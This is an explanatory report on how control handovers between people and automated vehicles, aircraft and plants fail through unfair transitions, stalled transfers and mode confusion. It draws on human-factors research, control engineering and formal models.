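# How control handovers between people and automation fail: unfair transitions, stuck transitions and mode confusion

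## Control handovers and the three ways they fail

A control handover is the transfer of control of a vehicle, vessel or plant between a person and an automated system. It happens when a driver switches on cruise control, when an autopilot disconnects and the pilots must fly by hand, and when a reactor operator switches the control rods from automatic to manual. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators two main tasks, monitoring and taking over control. *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) applies this point to cars and adds that decades of research have found people to be poor supervisors. As automation improves, people supervise it for longer before they need to act.

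A hypothetical drive shows how a handover can go wrong. A woman is commuting on a motorway in a car that drives itself in ordinary traffic and lets her read. Ahead, a road crew has closed her lane with cones and painted temporary lines over the old ones. The car's automation cannot handle such markings, so when it detects them it should sound a takeover request, the signal that a human must resume control.

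Suppose the takeover request sounds late. The driver drops her tablet, grips the wheel and brakes, and the automation immediately gives her control. She doesn't know that a lorry is beside her, and she swerves round the cones into it.

If she instead gets plenty of warning, she has time to look up, see the cones, check her mirror and decide to pull in behind the lorry. To release the automation, she has to hold down two buttons on the wheel, but one of the presses does not register, so the automation keeps steering. Because it has detected no takeover, it brakes to a stop in a lane full of traffic while she struggles to turn the wheel against it.

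Or perhaps the car never signals a handover. Ten minutes earlier she brushed a stalk on the steering column and switched the car to a simpler mode, in which it still steers and keeps its distance but she has to watch the road. A small icon changed colour. She is still reading when the car follows the old lane lines into the cones.

The collision with the lorry is an unfair transition, in which the party receiving control lacks the time, the understanding of the situation or the plan it needs to control safely. The transfer itself worked mechanically. The driver of the stalled car understood the road and had a plan, but she was stuck in transition, meaning that a transfer had begun but not finished, which left control unclaimed, contested or only partly passed on. The reader who drove into the cones had mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which mode is active or what it does.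 Her mode error was to keep reading, an action that suited the mode she thought she was in.

To classify a case, an investigator therefore has to find out what information the receiving party had when it got control, whether the transfer ever finished, and what the operator believed about the automation. A case can combine these failures. For example, a driver may discover, with two seconds left to act, that she was supposed to be watching the road all along. She was confused about the mode, and she now faces an unfair transition as well. The receiving party can also be the automation. Someone who switches on automatic steering in heavy snow may hand the car to a system that cannot detect the lane.

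### Levels, modes and the driver's attention

The car in the example runs at Level 3 until she brushes the stalk and at Level 2 afterwards. The levels come from the SAE (Society of Automotive Engineers) scale, which runs from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the vehicle can drive itself anywhere. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3 the driver may attend to other things but must respond to a takeover request. At Level 4 the system must reach safety by itself if nobody responds.

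Below Level 5, all of this holds only inside the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and perhaps hours of the day for which its makers designed it. The roadworks lay outside that domain. Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025) point out in *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?* that automation therefore comes and goes within a single trip, and that an overnight software update can add features. They expect both kinds of variation to confuse drivers.

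A mode is a state of the automation that determines which tasks it performs and how it responds to inputs. It is more specific than a level, and one car may offer several modes. The woman in the example was mistaken about what her car was doing that morning, though she could have known that it was a Level 3 car.

Levels also describe what drivers should do, which is a poor guide to what they actually do. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, therefore based their account on actual behaviour. They split driving into steering, speed control and monitoring, and define "driving states" by who is performing each task at the time. When the automation steers and controls speed, a driver who watches permanently is in State 3, one who watches on and off is in State 4, and one who does not watch at all is in State 5. All three drivers may be using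 the same technology. Our reader was supposed to be in State 3 under the rules of Level 2, but she was in State 5 because she was looking at her tablet. That difference is hard to describe using levels alone.

By reading, she loses situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding it and foreseeing how it will develop. Lu and colleagues represent the driver's monitoring by a single number, alpha, which is 1 for a driver who watches actively and knows what is going on, and 0 for one asleep at the wheel. The measure is crude, since a driver can stare at the road and take in nothing, or watch the traffic closely and misjudge it. But it captures what researchers call being out of the loop, when an operator has stopped controlling or monitoring and has lost track of the situation.

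Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, list reduced attention, drowsiness, the loss of unused skills and the loss of situation awareness among the problems that come with that condition. Van Nes and colleagues add that people perform badly when they have too little or too much to do. A takeover request can move a driver from having too little to do to having too much within seconds.

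### Six kinds of transfer

Lu and colleagues classify transfers of control by whether the transfer is required, who initiates it, and who is in control afterwards. Two possible answers to each question would give eight types, but they count six because they hold that automation never initiates an optional transfer. A driver may take the wheel for pleasure, whereas automation follows rules its programmers built in, so they count every transfer it starts as required. The examples below are mostly adapted from theirs. Adaptive cruise control, which appears twice, holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front.

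| Who initiates | Required? | Who controls afterwards | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | No | Driver | On a quiet motorway, a driver switches off adaptive cruise control because she feels like driving. |
| Driver | Yes | Driver | A driver notices that the car is drifting out of its lane without any warning, and takes the wheel. |
| Driver | No | Automation | A driver switches on adaptive cruise control at the start of a long, easy stretch. |
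| Driver | Yes | Automation | A driver who suddenly feels faint hands the driving to the car. |
| Automation | Yes | Driver | A traffic jam assistant switches itself off because the driver's hands have been off the wheel too long. |
| Automation | Yes | Automation | The car brakes by itself because the driver has not reacted to a vehicle ahead. |

Lu and de Winter's earlier version had only four types because it did not classify transfers by whether they were required. Its distinction between active and passive transfers bears directly on unfairness. In an active transfer, the party that initiates it ends up in control, as when a driver reaches for the wheel, while in a passive transfer the other party does. Lu and de Winter reason that whoever asks for control is usually ready for it, so the danger lies in passive transfers, especially those where the automation passes control to the driver.

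That rule is sensible but has at least one awkward exception. The driver who notices the car drifting is responding to a silent failure, which no signal announces. Her takeover counts as active because she initiates it, yet she has had no preparation, less than a driver who gets a takeover request. Lu and colleagues also concede that an optional takeover can be unsafe when the driver has hardly been watching. How much notice the receiving party gets is a better guide to fairness than who initiates the handover, so it is useful to add the division in *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations*, which separates scheduled handovers from emergency and non-emergency ones.

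Their model also shows where a transfer can stall. It represents control as two pairs of switches, one pair for steering and one for speed, with a switch in each pair for the driver and another for the automation. When exactly one switch in each pair is on, control is traded, meaning that one party holds each task at a time. When both are on, the driver and the automation share control, and the weight given to each can be adjusted, as when a steering wheel nudges a driver back towards the lane while she steers. When both are off, nobody controls the task. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen but don't count it as a driving state, since neither party is driving.

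They also leave out failed transfers. Their six types describe completed transitions in retrospect, and they set aside an earlier notation for failed and refused transitions because they consider an intended transition that fails hard to define formally. The model also excludes mode errors. These choices are reasonable for a classification of what drivers and automation actually do. As a result, the table can include an unfair transition, because control did change hands, but not a stuck one. Mode confusion may occur before, during or after any of the six types.

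### Handover and takeover happen together

Researchers have used "handover" and "takeover" inconsistently, which makes studies hard to compare. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving published from 2013 onwards and traced the inconsistencies to 73 of them. Some researchers used "takeover" for the driver's part in a transfer, others for the entire transfer. "Handover" sometimes meant the automation's part in passing on control, sometimes the same thing as "takeover", and sometimes a transfer from the driver to the car.

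Maggi and colleagues propose using "handover" and "takeover" for two parallel processes that occur in every transfer. The handover is one party giving up part or all of the driving task, and the takeover is the other party taking on that part. In the motorway example, the car performs the handover and the woman performs the takeover. The roles reverse when she switches the automation on again.

Distinguishing takeover from handover matters because the two processes can fall out of step. Many systems recognise a takeover only when the driver steers or brakes beyond some threshold. By then she may have been watching the road and preparing for several seconds, so her takeover is well under way before the car's handover has begun. Maggi and colleagues suspect that this lag makes the transition worse, especially in demanding situations. If we used a single word for the whole event, we would miss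 the lag. We would also miss the case of the driver whose second button does not register, who has begun to take over from a car that is not handing over control.

"Takeover time" is also used loosely. Maggi and colleagues trace one meaning to an influential experiment from 2013, in which it was the interval between the request and the critical event. In a later international standard, it is the interval before the driver intervenes. A takeover time of seven seconds could therefore mean that the system gave a long warning or that the driver was slow to respond. In the sections that follow, takeover time means the time from the request to the human's first deliberate control action, and time budget means the time from the request to the critical event.

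Maggi and colleagues call the party that requests a transition the "initiator" and the party that receives the request the "receiver". When a car asks its driver to take over, the driver is the receiver and also gets control. But when a driver presses a button to take back control, the automation is the "receiver", even though it is about to lose control. In this report, the receiving party is always the one that gets control, and the giving party is the one that gives it up, regardless of who made the request.

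In their scheme, a receiver need not comply with a request. If a driver ignores one, the car has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually an automatic stop. A car that monitors its driver might one day reject the driver's request for control.

### Where the labels come from

Mode confusion is an established term. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) attributes it to discrepancies between the operator's mental model of the machine and the machine's actual state. Van Nes and colleagues also include not knowing how tasks are divided between driver and system. This addition is useful because a driver can read the dashboard icon correctly and still be wrong about what that mode will do at a row of traffic cones.

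The other two phrases are much rarer. In *Safe Transitions Between a Driver and an Automated Driving System*, Johansson, Nilsson and Larsson (2017) list unfair transition, mode confusion and stuck in transition as risks that the designers of a Level 4 car must handle through its controls and displays. Vinnova (2020), the Swedish innovation agency, lists the paper among the work of ESPLANADE, a project on the safety of automated vehicles. The two phrases work best as descriptive labels when applied to aircraft, ships and plants, where more familiar terms describe most of the same problems.

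An out-of-the-loop takeover is the nearest of these to an unfair transition. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising fleets of drones, names the out-of-the-loop problem and mode error as the two key failures of control transitions. Unfair transitions are a slightly broader category than out-of-the-loop takeovers, though. They include a handover to a fully attentive driver who has stayed in the loop but cannot be expected to cope with half a second's warning. They also include handovers to automation in conditions it cannot manage.

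Neither of the failures in *FleetScape* covers a transfer that stalls. The closest established term is "failed transfer of control", which Merat and Louw use when they list managing such failures among the topics that need more research. The term is broader, because a transfer can also fail by never starting. In the nuclear industry, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, describe inadequate takeovers as "prolonged, spontaneous, incorrect, incomplete". Of these, "prolonged" and "incomplete" describe being stuck. Their catalogue of hazardous behaviour covers transfers in both directions and distinguishes a human who takes control without being fully aware of the state of the process from one who does not complete the takeover.

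The distinction matters to designers because preventing one failure can cause another. Merat and Louw think it sensible to give people less authority to take control after a long automated stretch, and they ask whether a properly working system should cede control to an impaired driver who requests it. Refusing would prevent an unfair transition but could leave the driver and the car both trying to steer. Johansson and colleagues face a similar problem in their worked example, where they find it sufficient to place safety requirements on a control's sensor and lock, and none on the displays. Such a lock has to stay shut when a driver brushes against it by accident and open when she means it to.

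## Theory of unfair and stalled transfers

A driver who takes over from an automated car has to stop what she was doing, work out what is happening on the road and get her hands and feet to the controls. Each step takes time and can go wrong.

### Ten stages of a transfer

*Interrupted by my car?* (Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues, 2019) divides a handover into ten stages, adapting a 2009 model by Boehm-Davis and Remington of how people handle interruptions. In an automated car, driving is the interruption. At stage 0, the driver is busy with something else, such as e-mail on a tablet.

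1. An alert sounds, or the driver interrupts herself because she notices something, such as heavier rain. She can overlook a warning light, and a loud radio can drown out a chime. After enough false alarms, she may ignore a real one. Janssen and colleagues also cite brain studies suggesting that unexpected sounds register less when people are driving or when an automated car is driving them.
2. She looks away from the e-mail for the first time. People like to stop at a natural breakpoint, such as the end of a message, so she may put this off. In studies outside driving, some people stuck with their original task although a more urgent one was waiting, which researchers call cognitive lock-up.
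3. She orients herself to the road and the car. This takes longer in complicated traffic, and longer still if she has not been glancing up. If she rushes it, she can miss a merging lane.
4. She puts the e-mail aside, but her mind may stay on it. Strayer and colleagues found that drivers' reactions were slower for up to 27 seconds after they had finished using a device in the car. Janssen and colleagues want to see that result replicated.
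5. She takes physical control of at least part of the driving. She may do so before she understands the road. The motorway driver whose button press did not register got stuck here.
6. She drives. In a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), it took drivers up to 35 to 40 seconds to steer as steadily as they did without automation.
7. She stops driving, because she hands control back or because the car takes it. After driving through snow by hand, she may trust the car with a road that is still too slippery for it.
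8. She stops watching the traffic. If the car took control and she missed the signal, she may think she is still driving, which is mode confusion.
9. She finds her place in the e-mail. If she expects this to be difficult, she may have kept half her mind on the message while she was driving.
10. She gets back to work, and nobody can assume that she is watching the road when the next request comes.

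The numbered stages need not occur in strict order. Between stages 2 and 5, the driver may look back and forth between tablet and road several times, and she may do the same after handing control back. A driver who interrupts herself probably already knows something about the traffic and can pass through some stages almost at once.

Janssen and colleagues illustrate the effect of notice with two invented drives. In one, the car gives a warning three kilometres before some roadworks and asks the driver to act within 30 seconds. She sees that she has time, finishes writing her last two sentences and takes over calmly. In the other, the warning comes 10 seconds before the roadworks. The driver drops the tablet, overlooks a merge, struggles to stay in the lane and nearly crashes. Afterwards she hurries back to her half-written e-mail and has to reread it from the start. The comparison favours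 early warnings slightly more than it appears to, because three kilometres takes over 80 seconds at 130 km/h, which leaves the first driver nearly a minute even if she uses all of her 30 seconds.

The framework also shows that a single measurement can miss a lot. Takeover time, for instance, runs only to about stage 5, when the driver first acts on the controls. *Am I driving or are you or are we both?* (Wintersberger, Green and Riener, 2017) distinguishes a "sufficient" handover, when the driver is physically able to steer and control speed, from a "full" one, when she also has complete situation awareness. Most studies measure only the time to a sufficient handover, so a driver can have an excellent takeover time and still not know what is in the next lane.

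### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The stages describe a driver who can drive well given time to prepare. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gave reasons to doubt that assumption. She wrote mostly about process plants, such as chemical works, where operators watch automatic controllers and step in when something goes wrong.

She argues that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes taking over in abnormal conditions. The automation has removed the easy parts of the job, which also gave the operator practice for the hard parts.

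Lack of practice affects manual skill first. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, she makes few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. A beginner overcorrects, and the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge pointed out that the sense of how far and when to adjust fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner when she takes over. If the output then swings, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last adjustment. She is also probably taking over because of a fault, so she needs more skill than usual even though hers has faded.

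Knowledge also fades. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used that time to form predictions and partial decisions, which they couldn't have got from a glance at the dials. An operator who has to take over immediately must act without them.

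Monitoring does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The operator then takes over late, when the process is already in trouble. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

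Her remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. In faster failures, thoroughly rehearsed responses may give operators more time. She required a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. To keep skills alive, she suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also need general strategies. The most successful automation may need the most expensive training, because its operators get so little practice on the job.

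*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how often takeovers fail. Some of the studies it cites complicate its argument. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but planned more in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. So automation can leave a person better prepared if she uses the spare attention to follow the problem, which the driver with the tablet isn't doing.

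### A test of fairness

Given these stages, a transfer to a human is fair only if the time budget is long enough for the person to notice the request, get into position, understand the situation and act on it.

time budget ≥ noticing + repositioning + understanding + acting

At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres a second. The times below are illustrative assumptions for a driver who has been reading and needs to change lanes before reaching some cones.

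| What the driver has to do | Assumed time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | 1 s | 36 m |
| Put down the tablet, take the wheel and find the pedals | 1.5 s | 54 m |
| Understand the road ahead and check the next lane | 3 s | 108 m |
| Change lanes | 3 s | 108 m |
| Total | 8.5 s | 306 m |

With a time budget of 10 seconds, the request comes 360 metres before the cones, and the driver finishes taking over with 1.5 seconds, or 54 metres, to spare. With a budget of 2 seconds, the request comes 72 metres before the cones, and she reaches them while still getting hold of the wheel.

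Two seconds would be too short even for someone with her foot over the brake. If she braked very hard, at 8 metres per second squared, from the instant of the request, she would still hit the cones at about 43 km/h. She could steer round them only if she already knew that the next lane was clear.

The car can extend the budget by slowing down, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, includes deceleration among the things an automated system may do when it issues a request. Slowing down helps much more when the budget is already long. Moderate braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would extend the 2-second budget to about 2.2 seconds, but in the 10-second case it would stop the car 144 metres before the cones.

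The sum is only a rough guide. It can overstate the time needed because some steps overlap, as when a driver looks at the road while reaching for the wheel. But the table also assumes she drives normally as soon as she takes over, which the findings on lingering distraction and unsteady steering contradict. Janssen and colleagues cite studies that put the minimum for a last-minute warning at 5 to 8 seconds, and describe 20 to 40 seconds as the current guess for an early warning.

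Wintersberger and colleagues point out that studies often report a minimum or mean handover time, but a safe budget has to be long enough for nearly everyone. A driver who needs 6 seconds rather than 3 to understand the scene takes 11.5 seconds in total, so the 10-second budget is unfair to her. If someone no longer has the skill to carry out the manoeuvre, no budget is long enough.

### When automation receives control

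Automation can also receive control without the information it needs. The clearest example comes from industrial control, where engineers have a standard remedy for the problem.

Take a controller that sets the opening of a valve to keep the liquid in a tank at a chosen level. Its output, u, is

u = Kp·e + I

Here e is the error, the chosen level minus the measured one, and Kp is a fixed number that sets how strongly the controller reacts to it. The integral term, I, accumulates past errors, which lets the controller hold the valve open by the right amount even when the current error is zero.

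Suppose an operator is holding the valve at 40% by hand. The level is right, so e is zero, but the integral term I is still 70%, left over from when the tank needed more liquid. When she switches to automatic, the output becomes Kp × 0 + 70%, and the valve jumps 30 percentage points. The jump raises the level, and the controller then has to correct an error it caused.

To prevent the jump, engineers use "bumpless transfer". Before the switch, the controller sets

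I = 40% − Kp·e

so that the output is Kp·e + 40% − Kp·e, which is 40% whatever the error. If Kp is 2 and the error is 5 points, I becomes 30%, the error contributes 10%, and the valve stays where the operator left it. From there the controller makes its own adjustments.

Rockwell Automation's industrial controller documentation, *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, describes this calculation as automatic. While the process is in manual, the controller keeps recalculating its integral term to match the operator's setting. The course notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* explain that jumps can also occur because the controller reacts at the moment of the switch to the whole gap between the chosen and measured values. They solve this by letting only the integral term respond to the chosen value, so that the controller closes the gap gradually. They also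 recommend measuring the valve's actual position, since a valve can stick or someone can move it by hand.

Arriving early brought Bainbridge's operators up to date before they had to act. Setting the integral term does something similar for the controller, but it takes only a moment, whereas the operators needed a quarter of an hour or more.

A smooth start doesn't help if the automation is pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a driver might hear an ambulance behind her and begin to pull onto the hard shoulder. Halfway across, she switches on automatic steering so that she can look in her mirrors. The system detects the lane lines and the car's position, but not her reason for leaving the lane. It steers smoothly back into the lane, in front of the ambulance.

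This transfer is unfair because the automation has no access to the driver's plan. One response is to infer it. In *Mixed-Initiative Control Synthesis*, Ahlberg and Dimarogonas study a vehicle that a person and an autonomous system control together, and the system has to estimate the person's task from her control inputs. But a driver who lets go of the wheel stops supplying those inputs. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest that a transfer in the middle of a manoeuvre could be gradual or delayed. A delay would give our driver time to reach the shoulder, while a gradual transfer would take her back into the lane more slowly.

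### How a transfer stalls

A delay raises the question of who controls the car in the meantime. A transfer can be described as a protocol, a fixed sequence of signals between two parties. One party requests a transfer and the other acknowledges the request. The system checks that the receiving party is ready, authority over the controls passes to that party, and both parties receive confirmation of who now has control.

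In a car, the request might be a chime, which the driver might acknowledge by pressing a button. A camera could then check that she is looking at the road before the car releases the steering and displays the word "manual". Many real systems combine these steps. If a car gives up control as soon as the driver turns the wheel hard enough, that one movement acknowledges the request, counts as proof that she is ready and transfers control, even though a sleeping driver could make the same movement by slumping against the wheel.

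The protocol can stall because the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. The driver may be asleep or wearing earphones, or the chime may be broken. The automation is then still in control, and it may soon leave its operational design domain.

A transfer can also stall because each party is waiting for the other. For example, a car may release the steering only when it detects a firm turn of the wheel, while the driver holds the wheel lightly to avoid fighting the car before it lets go. The opposite can also happen: the car has released the steering, but the driver is still waiting for a sign that it has, so nobody is steering. A confirmation signal would help, but she could miss it, and requiring her to acknowledge it would add another signal that could be missed.

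Repeated override is a more active kind of stall. It can happen under mixed-initiative control, in which both the person and the automation may take control without asking. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes such a system, built for disaster-response robots. The operator could drive the robot with a joypad or click on a map and let it find its own way. Either the operator or a software switcher that monitored the robot's performance could change between these modes. In a simulated arena, operators navigated better, had a lower workload and did better on a second task than with a system that only they could switch. When the researchers moved to a physical robot, they identified conflict for control between the operator and the switcher as a major challenge.

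Such a conflict could keep going even though every change of control succeeds. For example, an operator slows down to look for a casualty, and the switcher classifies her slow progress as poor performance and turns on autonomous navigation. She switches back and continues searching, but her progress is still slow, so the switcher intervenes again.

The remaining case is a transfer of only some functions. In the model by Lu and colleagues, steering and speed have separate switches, so one can be transferred without the other. For example, a driver brakes, which cancels the cruise control, but the automatic steering stays on and works against her when she tries to swerve. Or she takes the wheel and assumes that the car is still controlling its speed when it is not. Partial transfers are harmless when both parties intend them, but a transfer has stalled if the receiving party needed the whole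 task and got only part of it. The driver may not find out until she needs the missing function.

### The price of waiting for proof

A designer could prevent unfair transfers by having the car keep control until the driver proves that she is ready. The transfer then stalls if she is asleep or if the camera fails to recognise her face in low sun. A timeout prevents the stall by passing control after a fixed number of seconds, but it allows an unfair transfer, because a driver who has not responded by then is put in charge of the car.

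The quality of the proof that a driver is ready also matters. Hands on the wheel are easy to detect but are weak evidence of what the driver understands. If the designer requires more, such as a glance at the road and at each mirror, fewer unprepared drivers will get control, but a larger number of prepared drivers will have to wait for it.

A safe fallback avoids the dilemma. If the driver has not shown by the deadline that she is ready, the automation cancels the transfer and stops the car. But the fallback also takes time. With the illustrative figures used above, moderate braking from 130 km/h to a stop takes 12 seconds and 216 metres. If the request comes 360 metres before the cones, the car has to start braking after 144 metres, which gives the driver only 4 of the 8.5 seconds she needs. To leave room for both her full response and the stop, the request would have to come 522 metres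 before the cones, a time budget of 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h.

She could still take over while the car was slowing, so a 10-second budget can still work. But many drivers who would have managed to take over will find their car braking on a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous. The automation must also be able to stop the car, possibly with the same sensors that could not handle the roadworks. Some machines cannot stop safely at all. Bainbridge noted that an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised because the crew cannot shut it down.

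### Formal work on safe handover

Several groups have tried to turn these requirements into calculations. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on giving earlier notice. The proposed system includes a planner that simulates where the automation's current decisions will lead, using a simplified model of the car's position, its speed and the actions open to it. A second component holds a logical description of dangerous road situations and rates each predicted route by how many it contains and how serious they are.

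If the planner finds trouble ahead, it looks for an alternative that the automation can handle, which may avoid the handover. Otherwise the car can warn the driver early and explain why. Wiehr and colleagues proposed a simulator study to compare a plain beep, a beep preceded by an early request, a beep followed by an explanation, and all three together. The paper gives the design but no results, so it doesn't show whether explanations help a hurried driver or just give her more to take in.

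Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, treat the request as a decision under uncertainty. Their car has an autonomous mode, a manual mode and an emergency mode in which it stops. At each moment it uses all its data so far, D, to forecast the driving conditions, G, a number of steps, k, into the future. It then calculates the probability that those conditions will fall outside the operational design domain, 𝒢:

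Pr(G at time t + k is outside 𝒢, given D at time t)

If this probability exceeds one threshold, the driver gets a standard warning. If it exceeds a higher one, she gets a critical warning, and the car should leave autonomous mode. The same method forecasts the driver's condition from measurements such as head position and blinking, and the model uses that forecast to assess how well she would drive if she took over. The model thus treats readiness as a probability, which suits the evidence better than a yes or no.

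Ríos Insua and colleagues require the forecast to reach at least as far ahead as the driver's reaction time plus a safety buffer, which is close to the fairness test above. Their example forecast has 10 steps of half a second, or five seconds in total. This is at the bottom of the range that Janssen and colleagues give for last-minute warnings, and well short of the 8.5 seconds assumed here for the reading driver. The forecast can be lengthened, but forecasts generally become less certain further ahead, so earlier warnings will tend to produce more false alarms.

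Other researchers account for human imperfection when designing the controller. In *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2016) use software for analysing probabilistic models to generate control protocols that allow for uncertainty in how an operator interacts with the system. Their example is a remotely operated, partly autonomous drone that monitors a road network. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (2018), the person can intervene at any time, and a controller blends her commands with the robot's while guaranteeing that the result is safe.

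Blending removes the abrupt change of authority, and with it many opportunities to stall, but the controller limits the person's commands whenever its model classes them as unsafe. If the model is wrong, perhaps because it includes an obstacle that is not there, she may be unable to override it. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the model, including any model of the person. Ríos Insua and colleagues give "aware", "sleepy" and "distracted" as examples of driver states. A driver who is wide awake and watching the road, but wrongly believes that her car will steer around traffic cones, would probably count as aware.

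## Formal models of mode confusion

Mode confusion can take at least three forms. A driver who brushes the stalk and changes the mode without noticing is wrong about which mode is active. Another driver knows which mode is active but wrongly expects it to steer around traffic cones. A third knows both the active mode and what it can do, but looks away for half a minute because she doesn't realize that it requires her to watch the road. A clearer dashboard icon would help only the first driver.

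*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, traces mode confusion to three causes that roughly match these errors. SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is a standard for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The examples below come from the study.

| What the driver gets wrong | Cause | Example |
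|---|---|---|
| Which mode is active | Incorrect perception of system behaviour | A driver presses the button next to the one for hands-off steering, sees no feedback and lets go of the wheel. |
| What the mode does | Incorrect knowledge of system functioning | A driver believes that emergency braking reacts to every obstacle, but it detects only vehicles. |
| What the mode demands | Incorrect interpretation of safety implications | A driver takes her eyes off the road, unaware that the system cannot handle complex merges. |

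The match is loosest in the top row, because incorrect perception also includes misreading a single action while knowing which mode is on. For example, a driver may know that cruise control is on, feel the car slow down on a hill, and wrongly think the cruise control has reacted to traffic.

An older, two-part distinction, which van der Ploeg and colleagues attribute to Andrew Monk, separates general awareness of the modes and their functions from knowledge of which mode is active now. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV similarly distinguishes general from transient confusion. This division is practical because a researcher can test general knowledge before a drive but has to ask about the active mode during it. However, SWOV's category of general confusion includes not knowing what the user is supposed to do. It therefore combines the lower two rows of the table, even though a driver can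 know every limit of her car's automated steering and still not realise how closely she has to watch it.

Behaviour alone rarely reveals which error a driver has made. Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that a slow reaction may come from distraction or a high workload rather than confusion. The causes also compound one another, because a driver who misunderstands how a system works will misread its signals.

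### Designs that breed confusion

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her group identified six design features that make mode confusion more likely: indirect mode changes, inconsistent behaviour, lack of feedback, ambiguous interfaces, unintended side effects and limits on the operator's authority (cited in Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004, *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*).

An indirect mode change is one the operator did not command. For example, a car's automatic steering might switch off because the lane lines have faded, while its cruise control stays on. The driver has done nothing that would prompt her to check the display.

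The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* describes inconsistent behaviour as automation responding the same way in most modes but differently in one or a few. In a BMW that van der Ploeg and colleagues tested on the road, pressing the accelerator overrode the distance control, except in the Level 3 mode, where it did nothing unless the driver also held the wheel properly. A driver learns the usual response in the modes she uses every day and then expects it in the mode that differs. The manufacturer can hardly be blamed for this exception, because it follows a United Nations regulation.

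Poor feedback leaves the driver unaware of a mode change or unsure what it means. The problem is worse if one control has several effects, as with a lever that selects one mode when pulled once and another when pulled twice. If the display doesn't clearly confirm the result, the driver can rely only on her memory of what she meant to do. A control can also have a side effect, as when turning the wheel cancels the automatic steering but leaves the cruise control on.

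Designers can use the list to look for possible sources of mode confusion, but they can't ban everything on it. People want automatic emergency braking, for example, because it acts without a command. Designers also need to know which confusions a combination of features can produce and how often they are likely to occur.

### Modes as hidden states

Christian Janssen, who also led the work on the ten stages of a transfer, proposed a way to estimate how often mode confusion occurs. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Janssen, Boyle and colleagues, 2019) starts with the simplest case, in which adaptive cruise control is either on or off and the driver believes it is one or the other. Two of the four combinations are errors. In a "miss", the driver believes the automation is on when it is off, so she is under-prepared and fails to act. In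 a "false alarm", she believes it is off when it is on, so she is over-prepared and thinks she has to act.

To show how these combinations arise over time, they use a hidden Markov model. Such a model describes a system that moves between states an observer cannot see directly, but which produce signals the observer can see. Here the hidden states are the car's modes, and the signals are the driver's beliefs. The model has two sets of probabilities:

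- aᵢⱼ is the probability that a car now in mode i will be in mode j at the next step.
- bᵢₖ is the probability that the driver holds belief k while the car is in mode i.

For each mode i, the values of aᵢⱼ add up to 1 because the car must be in some mode next, and the values of bᵢₖ add up to 1 because the driver must hold some belief.

The word "hidden" describes the mode from the driver's point of view. The car can record its own mode, so what an engineer has to infer is the driver's belief about it. Janssen, Boyle and colleagues suggest that the car could infer this belief itself. If the car is drifting sideways and the driver does not react, she may think that the automatic steering is on.

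They apply the framework to a Tesla Model S with a lever behind the steering wheel. One pull turns on adaptive cruise control, and two quick pulls also turn on automatic steering. Pressing the brake returns the car to manual control, but turning the wheel cancels only the automatic steering.

Suppose a driver pulls twice and only one pull registers. She believes she can just watch, but nobody is steering, so this is a miss. Another driver turns the wheel to take back full control. She believes she now controls the speed as well, but the adaptive cruise control is still on, so this is a false alarm. Calling her "over-prepared" understates the risk, because her car may accelerate unexpectedly if the slower car ahead moves out of the way.

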